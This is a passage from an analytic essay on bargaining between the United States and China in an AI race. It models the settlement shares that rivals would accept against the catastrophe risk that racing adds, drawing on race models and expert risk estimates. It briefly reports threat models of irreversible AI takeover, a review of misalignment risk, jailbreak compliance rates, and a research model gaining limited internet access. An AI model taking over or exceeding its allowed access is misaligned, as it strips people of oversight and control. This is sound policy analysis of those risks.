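| 50% | 98.0% | none | 20% |
| 90% | 60.2% | none | 20% |
| 95% | 36.9% | none | 20% |
| 99% | 8.8% | none | 20% |

The logarithmic pair usually has a far larger surplus to share, but once the leader's chance of winning passes about 97.6%, a linear pair facing a 20% added risk has the larger surplus.

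The range of odds at which both parties would accept an even split also differs. In Forethought's model, an even split suits both powers as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. For linear valuers with an added risk of 20%, it suits both only between 37.5% and 62.5%. With an added risk of 10%, the limits are about 44% and 56%, and with no added risk, the two sides must have exactly equal chances. (If the added risk is above 50%, even a party certain to win would accept half.) A negotiator who treats an even split as the natural compromise could easily miss a deal that linear valuers would have accepted at sixty-forty.

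### What rough parity adds

A popular argument for cooperation is that the closer the race, the more sense it makes to call it off. Goldstein and Salib (2025) make this argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, responding to Americans who thought that a strong new Chinese model meant the United States had to race harder. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles should run, but two runners who are both on the starting line should cancel the race if they can agree to.

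Some of this holds for linear valuers. A country that finds it has lost its lead should lower its estimate of p, which lowers its threshold. If the American chance of winning drops from 80% to 50%, with an added risk of 20%, the smallest share the United States should accept drops from 64% to 40%. China's threshold rises by the same 24 points, from 16% to 40%. Parity therefore makes an even split acceptable to both countries, but the range of splits both should accept is no wider, and they have no more to gain from agreeing.

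Goldstein and Salib also point out that parity makes the outcome more variable, with both riches and ruin looking likely. They present this as a reason for risk-averse countries to settle, but it does not apply to a linear valuer.

The footrace seems persuasive even without risk aversion because the race itself is destructive. A risk-neutral runner who values their life at more than $50 million should still cancel an even race, because the loser's death destroys more than the winner gains. In the base case, an AI race wastes nothing unless there is a catastrophe, because the winner gets the galaxies that the loser doesn't.

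Their article makes another argument that does not need risk aversion. If each step ahead is worth more than the last, the first step from a tie is worth the least, and the opponent can match it anyway. This gives a risk-neutral country a good reason not to spend heavily on a tied race, but a weaker reason to give up a chance of winning, because increasing returns also make gambles attractive to whoever is ahead. In the article's illustration, an AI 5% better than the rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, and one 10% better might bring 20%. A risk-neutral country with the 5% edge should therefore risk it for an even chance of a 10% edge or none.

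The arguments a linear valuer can use come mostly from a companion piece, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). In it, Goldstein and Salib argue that racing gives each side a reason to spend less on aligning and controlling its AI, and gives a side that falls behind a reason to attack. Both claims are about a, and so is much of the appeal of the joint laboratory they propose. The laboratory would give the two countries roughly equal computing power for running its models, and it could watch for safety problems without a rival close behind.

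### Whether to settle early

Forethought concludes that the two powers should settle as early as they can. A rational forecaster can't expect their own probability to move in a particular direction, since they would already have moved it. But in the logarithmic model, a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. Suppose the American chance of winning is 80%, where the surplus is 84% of the total, and news is equally likely to shift that chance to 70% or 90%. The surplus will then be 93.5% or 60.2%, which averages about 77%, so waiting for the news loses about seven points on average.

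If the parties always divide the surplus evenly, the leader might still prefer to wait, because the option to race becomes more valuable on average as the odds spread. Forethought replies that the laggard can offer the leader a larger share. Signing early saves enough surplus that both sides are better off even after this concession.

None of this applies to linear valuers if the added risk stays the same. Their surplus is *a* both before and after the news, and each party's threshold stays the same on average. They could wait without losing anything, provided that waiting was safe.

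Rivals usually lose by delaying a settlement, because the race goes on in the meantime. Suppose racing adds a 20% risk in two equally dangerous stages, each of which removes about 10.6% of the chance of survival. If the rivals run the first stage before negotiating, they have only the 10.6% from the second stage left to divide, assuming they survive. Linear valuers lose from delay to the extent that it is dangerous. If nearly all the danger came in the last few months before decisive AI, they could talk for years and lose very little.

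That weakens the case for making a deal early. Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would settle enormous questions before understanding them, and might regret the terms. An early deal gives logarithmic valuers a larger surplus in return for that risk, while linear valuers get only whatever safety it provides.

### When one side is far ahead

The added risk, a, may not stay the same as a leader pulls away. In a 2024 essay urging the United States to compete hard, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of that lead by doing extra work on safety. If so, a falls as the odds become more lopsided, and the linear surplus shrinks.

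Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model such a choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with none for a state that wins after pausing. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A state far enough ahead may pause even though its rival doesn't, a situation the paper calls "Subversion".

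Their model is mainly meant for catastrophes that are worse than losing, but it becomes the linear base case if catastrophe and losing are equally bad and the winner gets everything. In their low-uncertainty setting, the formulas then imply that both states race until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 95%. Past that point, the leader does better by pausing. Pausing cuts its chance of finishing first from 95% to about 81%, but the risk of catastrophe, and with it the bargaining range, falls from 15% to about 3%, because only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. Most of the benefit goes to the laggard, whose expected share of everything rises from about 4% to 16%.

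The model leaves out war. Goldstein and Salib warn that a preventive attack may be the lagging side's last chance to stop its rival, which would make a large lead more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking such a war. They also doubt that the current American government would use a lead to improve safety.

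Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that a laggard would attack, though. Its political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the likely targets have nuclear weapons. But a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contends that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If so, the laggard would have less to fear and the leader couldn't take everything, so the winner-takes-all assumption would be wrong for both. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

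The added risk probably falls once a lead is so large that the laggard can do nothing about it, but the risk could easily rise before then as the lead grows.

### Why rivals miss deals that exist

A bargaining range shows only that a deal is possible. Fearon argues that the usual explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government to prevent it or each side's expectation of gaining from it, don't explain why the two sides fail to find a split they both prefer to fighting. He accepts three explanations: the sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

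Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The candidates could have alternated, though presumably nobody considered it. Galaxies are easy to divide, but control of a decisive AI may not be. Linear valuers, who don't mind swapping a share for an equal chance of everything, could still draw lots for it, as Mafia families apparently have done for construction contracts. The rivals would have to trust the loser to accept the result.

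Private information is harder to overcome. In the earlier example, the leader has a 70% chance of winning and puts the added risk at 20%. Suppose that a settlement is completely safe, but the leader doesn't know whether the laggard also puts the added risk at 20%, and would accept anything above 24%, or puts it at only 2%, and would hold out for 29.4%. Offering slightly more than 29.4% guarantees a deal and leaves the leader with about 70.6%. Offering slightly more than 24% leaves the leader with about 76% if the laggard accepts, and with a race worth 56% if the laggard refuses. If the leader is 80% sure that the laggard puts the risk at 20%, it should make the low offer, which is worth 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 56 = 72%, more than the 70.6% from a guaranteed deal. The leader then accepts a 20% chance of a race and a 4% chance of losing everything, even though the higher offer would have avoided both.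 Fearon proves the same result for war. A state's best demand carries some chance of war unless its losses from fighting would be too large relative to what it might gain.

Asking the laggard whether it is afraid of racing wouldn't help, because a frightened laggard does better by denying it. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States can make such warnings believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but these actions bring war closer. Similarly, racing may be the most convincing way for a laggard in AI to show that it isn't afraid to race.

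### When both sides expect to win

Rivals can also rule out a deal by being too optimistic about their chances of winning. Suppose the win probabilities they assign themselves sum to P rather than 1. Their thresholds then sum to P(1 − a). Both can accept a split only if that sum is less than 1, so a must exceed 1 − 1/P.

If two rivals each think they have a 65% chance of winning, their chances sum to a P of 1.3, and they can agree on a split only if the added risk from racing is above about 23%. At 20%, each would demand 52%, which adds up to more than the whole. The threshold is about 9% when P is 1.1, a third when P is 1.5, and a half when both sides are certain they will win. If the rivals are pessimistic and P is only 0.8, they can agree even if racing adds no risk, because a fifth of the whole is left to share after each gets the minimum it would accept.

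Logarithmic valuers can be far more overconfident than linear valuers and still agree. In Forethought's model, two powers that each put their chance of winning at 65% would each need only about 400 of the 10,000 units to accept a settlement. If both were 90% confident, they would each need just under 4,000, leaving about a fifth of the total. Linear valuers with the same 90% confidence could agree only if the added risk were above 44%.

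The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how such optimism can arise. According to Fearon, Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the estimates sum to 1.4, and linear valuers in an AI race with those beliefs would need an added risk of about 29% to agree on a split. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could hardly say so, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

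Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate of a war's likely outcome, and that each should distrust its own estimate if it knows the other has secrets. If they disagree only because war is complicated, Fearon attributes that to limited reasoning ability. The distinction matters for a theory of rational war, but both secrets and limited reasoning can prevent a deal.

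Rivals can easily disagree about their relative strength in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, and that a hidden cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it knows. They quote President Trump insisting that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." But in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, Americans were three times as likely to say that China was more advanced in AI as to say that the United States was, although many weren't sure. Pew asked who is ahead, not who will win, and the public won't be doing the negotiating, but the result is still a reason not to assume that both sides must be overconfident.

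Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is easiest. If the picture becomes clearer later, waiting could create a bargaining range where optimism had left none. The two rivals who each expect to win with a probability of 65% can't agree at the start of a race that adds a 20% risk over two equal stages. If they survive the first stage and their estimates have fallen to 55% each, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 98.4% of the total. They can then settle, with the remaining 1.6% to divide between them.

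## How much catastrophe risk racing adds

An evenly matched linear valuer should settle for no less than 45% of future resources if racing cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, but for as little as 25% if racing cuts it by half. To find out which applies, they need to know the probability of catastrophe if the rivals race and the probability if the rivals settle. Most people who publish estimates of AI catastrophe risk give a single figure that blends the two.

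Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and both think the rivals are as likely to settle as to race. One thinks AI is equally dangerous either way, so racing adds no risk, and an evenly matched rival should insist on a half share in any settlement. The other thinks a race carries a 40% risk and a settlement none, which also averages 20%. Racing then cuts the chance of survival from 100% to 60%, and the same rival should accept any share above 30%.

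An estimate of race risk alone still gives an upper limit on the added risk, which equals the race risk only if a settlement is perfectly safe. A party with an even chance in a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe should therefore never accept a settlement share below 42.5%.

### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

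A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. A linear valuer who sees no value in a rival's future has e = 1. A larger μ means the race depends more on skill and less on corner-cutting.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is about εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose that level of safety, or total safety if the figure is above 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 choose a safety level of one half, and their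 race ends in disaster half the time.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and it has to cut safety only far enough to stop the runner-up from competing. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1. At an enmity of 1, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
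|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams with a μ of 2 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 33% to 19% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Information raises the danger because a team without it has to choose its level of safety for the average case. Two teams that learn they are almost level know that slightly less safety could decide the race, so the winner takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the others are weak too. As skill becomes more important, this becomes rare faster than close finishes do. If rivals are less hostile and skill matters little, the risk can instead be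 higher when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, an enmity of one half and a μ of 1, it is 56%, compared with 42% when they know everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that total safety removes all danger and has no drawback except a worse position in the race. A team without rivals would choose total safety, so the risk under a settlement is zero, and each figure in the table is also the risk that racing adds. The model shows how rivalry can make teams careless, but it can't show how much of the danger from AI comes from carelessness.

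In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to two other assumptions: that the slightest edge guarantees victory, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Once they add luck to the model, knowing rivals' capabilities often reduces the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The race becomes more dangerous when the losers' AI can also cause disasters, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and every team has some reason to leave safety to the others.

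### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. When there are more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Presumably this is because safety spending benefits a firm only if that firm builds AGI first, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

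Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. To see how this can be rational, suppose for illustration that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −30, and whichever firm reaches AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Reaching AGI first is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × 30 = −9, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of winning. As Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

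In the base case, the worst outcome counts as zero, so winning can't have negative value for a linear valuer. But racing can still leave both sides worse off than a settlement would, even when it is each side's best response to the other's racing.

The model assumes that safety and speed compete for the same resources. It does not measure how much safety is lost for a given gain in speed, so it cannot be used to estimate how much risk racing adds. It does suggest that one firm's restraint might help, because a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously gives its competitors a reason to slow down too.

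### The loosest rival sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model without resources. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone.

In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of safety, even if some care much more about winning than others. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to the rival's level and improve its odds of winning at no extra risk, because the loosest player already determines whether the catastrophe happens. The most reckless player determines how loose the shared level has to be, because that player has the most to gain by going further. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too, since one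 player's restrictions protect nobody when another player has none.

How dangerous racing gets depends on how much a small technological advantage raises the chance of winning. In Polborn's example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, both measured against surviving but losing. With two players, the safest equilibrium has a 7% risk of catastrophe if a technology 10% stronger than the rival's wins 57% of the time, and a 42% risk if it wins 95% of the time.

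A linear valuer in the base case is more reckless than these players. It considers losing the race just as bad as a catastrophe, because either would leave it with none of the resources. With that preference, Polborn's formula gives risks of 60% and 94% instead of 7% and 42%, provided that unrestricted technology is at least that dangerous. Two linear valuers who race may therefore create far more danger than two ordinary firms would, and have more to gain by settling.

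Polborn's 2025 paper also finds that two is the most dangerous number of rivals when players would gain no more from winning than they would lose in a catastrophe. With more rivals, a slight loosening is less likely to beat everyone, while death is just as bad for the player who causes the catastrophe. For linear valuers, however, the same formula gives a risk that rises from 60% with two rivals to 71% with five. Extra firms also make things worse in a later paper that Polborn co-wrote.

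All players end up at the same level of safety because Polborn assumes that the risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If each player's technology added a separate danger, a player could reduce the total risk by staying careful, and some might choose to. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If it took costly investment, players with much less interest in winning might loosen their restrictions less than the others.

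### When danger slows the race by itself

The danger of a catastrophe can lead rivals to restrain themselves without an agreement, which leaves less risk for a settlement to remove. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what that research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

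If racing adds little catastrophe risk, it is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of added risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

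*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure makes firms deploy AI as quickly as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would stop if and only if their rivals did, and when they can't monitor each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up.

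Part of the disagreement probably comes from the models' different assumptions about what the loser gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps earning profits, so it has something to protect by slowing down. A linear valuer in a winner-takes-all race gets nothing if it loses, so it has much less reason to be careful.

### Estimates of the risk

None of these models gives the risk of an actual race. People have mostly relied on expert opinion to estimate it. In 2023, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents.

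*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers ran from 0% to 100%. For the paper, 241 language models answered the same question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence, since they learn from much of the same human writing.

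Prominent researchers and lab leaders disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Yoshua Bengio (20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10–25%), Paul Christiano (46%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%). It warns that they define "doom" differently and that such estimates are sensitive to assumptions about how institutions will respond. Two people could give the same estimate, one expecting a treaty and the other a race, and still disagree about how much risk racing adds.

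A few people say what conditions their risk estimates assume. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). An evenly matched rival who believed that figure should never accept less than a 15% share in a settlement, but would need an estimate of the risk under coordination to know how much more to demand. The organisers of a Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to the 2023 survey question and got a mean answer of 50.5% from their audience, but people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are not a random sample.

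*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, gives figures for both risks. In its example, independent assessors consider the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped the risk that each company could run, the chance would fall to about 40%. Racing would then cut the chance of survival by 58%, from about 60% to 25%. The group offers these numbers only "for the sake of example", and its slower alternative is American regulation that keeps the country ahead of China, rather than a settlement between the two.

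*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes the 75% risk and calculates how far a common speed limit on three labs could reduce it. The risk falls to 6% if the labs stretch the same period from 18 months to 69, but only to 47% if they can delay by no more than a year.

Gan's labs move much faster than they would under a common rule because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and loses ground to its rivals with every month of delay. Under the common rule, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard (close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small) by a quarter of a percentage point, whereas a racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points.

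Gan also considers a milder case, in which full speed carries a 25% risk and a government cap would reduce it to 10%. In a student draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) puts the chance of survival at about 25% in a race and 67% under a planner who weighs growth against danger.

For each pair, the table gives the smallest share that a linear valuer with an even chance of winning should accept. The first row counts all of the surveyed researchers' median risk estimate as risk from racing, though the researchers did not claim this.

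| Source of the figures | Race risk | Risk without racing | Added risk | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, all due to racing | 5% | 0% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Gan, milder case | 25% | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Gan, at most a year's delay | 75% | 47% | 53% | 24% |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 40% | 58% | 21% |
| Currie | 75% | 33% | 63% | 19% |
| Gan, full common rule | 75% | 6% | 73% | 13% |

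With low, middle and high values of 5%, 17% and 58% for the added risk, the evenly matched party's threshold falls from just under half to about a fifth, so an even split is acceptable at all three. For evenly matched rivals who can agree on halves, whether racing adds any risk matters much more than how much it adds. A leader with a 70% chance of winning also needs to know how much, because it should refuse half at the low and middle values but accept it at the high one.

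The high figures deserve less confidence than the count of them suggests, because three start from the same illustrative 75% and Currie's depends on parameters chosen partly for convenience. They are useful mainly for showing what a person would have to believe to accept a small share.

### What labs have done under pressure

It is hard to tell whether competition has weakened precautions, because nobody can observe the same labs without their rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make firms invest in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it also argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and it cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

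Labs have also stopped work in the middle of a race. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses count against the idea that no competitor can risk stopping, but they were short. In Gan's calibration, an 11-day delay improves a rival's odds against the lab by less than 3%, while lowering catastrophe risk from 75% to 47% takes a year's delay by every lab.

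In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Competition evidently hasn't ended outside scrutiny, but if limited capabilities are what keep the risk low, a race to increase them will remove that protection.

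Industry leaders have asked for help slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, soon said they agreed. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may want such rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect the firms of wanting protection from new competitors. The appeals fit both explanations, so they are only modest evidence that racing makes labs less careful.

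Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan doubts that it will slow the race. In the model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, and labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

The Manhattan Project suggests that rivalry doesn't cause all of the danger. Emery and colleagues attribute some of the project's haste to uncertainty about German progress towards a bomb. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war. A settlement between AI rivals would not by itself remove recklessness that doesn't depend on competition.

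### How a settlement could add danger

A settlement that slows development also lengthens the time people spend with dangerous systems they don't yet know how to control. In Gan's model, which includes this exposure, delay reduces risk only because safety research accumulates in the meantime. Each year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Without this effect, slowing down raises the risk in the model, and even labs under a common rule would go at full speed. A linear valuer who doubts that safety research will achieve much should therefore doubt that delay is worthwhile.

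A pause can also end badly if rivals abandon it. In both of Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it to train stronger systems. Rivals who resumed racing after two years would have sixteen times as much, enough to do capability research four times as fast as when the pause began. But in the model, those two years of safety research would also have removed about 87% of the danger at each later stage, so restarting would be worse than never pausing only if safety research made much less progress than Gan assumes.

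Secret projects become more dangerous for the same reason. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Two years into a mutual pause, it needs less than six months to close the same gap in capability. A government that discovers a hidden programme would have half as long to respond, and might attack or rush its own systems into use. Inspections help, but perhaps not at the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final breakout stage less stable.

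An agreement that leaves out a serious rival can make matters worse even if everyone who signed it complies. Gan examines rules that a leading country imposes on itself while a follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall probability for the world, because it slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A ban on using the newest models for AI research has the same effect. Requiring labs to reserve minimum amounts of computing power for customers and safety work spreads the delay over the whole period instead.

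A treaty that rationed chips among a few developers might also make catastrophe more likely. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. When only a few firms are racing, extra resources may lower the risk because firms can do more safety work alongside their capabilities work.

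Whoever enforces the agreement could also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks that capping each company's risk would be the best way to slow development if a government did it well, but acknowledges that such a cap is more open to malice and incompetence than a simple limit on computing. Officials who judge each company's risk could use that judgement to punish a company they disliked. An international body that controlled all advanced AI would have even more power. If it became a permanent tyranny, humanity might survive but lose most of its potential, which counts as an existential catastrophe.

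The base case already accounts for a tyranny produced by a race, because a linear valuer gets nothing if a rival wins and rules forever. A tyranny that grew out of the settlement would take away every party's share, so it belongs in the settlement risk. Suppose that a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a settlement reduces the risk of losing control of AI to 8%. An evenly matched party should accept any share above about 43.5%. If there is also a 5% chance that a settlement which avoids loss of control ends in permanent tyranny, the threshold rises to about 45.8%. At a 13% chance of tyranny, settling is about as dangerous as racing, and the party should accept no less than half.

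## The value of a future the rival controls

So far, we have assumed that a linear valuer places no value on a future that a rival controls. Few people who argue about the AI race think such a future would be worth nothing. Some think it would still contain a great deal of value, and others think it would be worse than an empty universe. People in the second group often conclude that their own side has to race, however dangerous racing is.

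### "If we stop, someone worse will win"

The best-known version of this argument is Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the 20- or 30-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, probably including the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

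Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory is that it might be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup, but robots that always obey would do neither. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, so his argument doesn't depend on American values being the right ones. This ought to appeal to longtermists, since a mistake that nobody can correct might determine how billions of galaxies are governed.

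Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he says, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he can't see what would persuade them to stop.

The rival might also be less careful. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, and its figures mostly concern misuse by people. A model that refuses to help build a weapon could still escape its developers' control. But a lab that skips the easier tests for misuse is probably not doing the harder tests for loss of control.

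Aschenbrenner calls the obvious solution, a treaty, "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. He would rather the democracies build a lead of about two years, use some of that time to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that China has lost. Amodei similarly proposes restricting chip sales to slow China down and give the democracies time to be careful.

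The argument is still popular with politicians. After Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Leavy (2026) made the same objection in the headline of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

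### Racing, ceding and settling

"If we stop" can mean ceding or settling. A party cedes if it stops while its rival carries on, which leaves the rival with everything unless there is a catastrophe. It settles if both stop racing and each gets a share. Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that racing is better than ceding, and they may well be right, but someone could accept that and still prefer a settlement to either. Their separate objection to settling is that no agreement would hold. If that is true, the share on offer isn't secure, whatever the rival is like.

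Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, also thinks that advocates of racing conflate several claims. It might be good for the United States to get a decisive advantage but still a bad idea to race for one, because other countries will react. A US congressional commission has recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Mateusz found little evidence that China was seeking world domination through AI, and warns that an American project could provoke the Chinese effort it was supposed to beat. If so, a country that held back might not be giving anything up.

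A leader can also keep racing at less than full speed. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at ten to one, which amounts to a lead of a year or two. Contributors to Lawfare say that AI knowledge leaks, so sprinting ahead often speeds up the competition.

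If these estimates are right, slowing down a bit sacrifices much less than ceding. But a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead isn't a settlement, because it offers China no share of anything. The experts Qi quotes in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times see both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't as trying to contain China.

### An early attempt to put numbers on it

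A Monte Carlo model posted online in 2024 compared racing first with ceding, then with campaigning for an international project. Such a model repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities to show the spread of possible results. This one assigned a value of 0 to extinction and an average value of 1 to a world in which an international consortium builds transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society). Its creator acknowledged that the other main inputs were guesses.

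| Who builds transformative AI | Average risk of catastrophe | Average value without one |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 |
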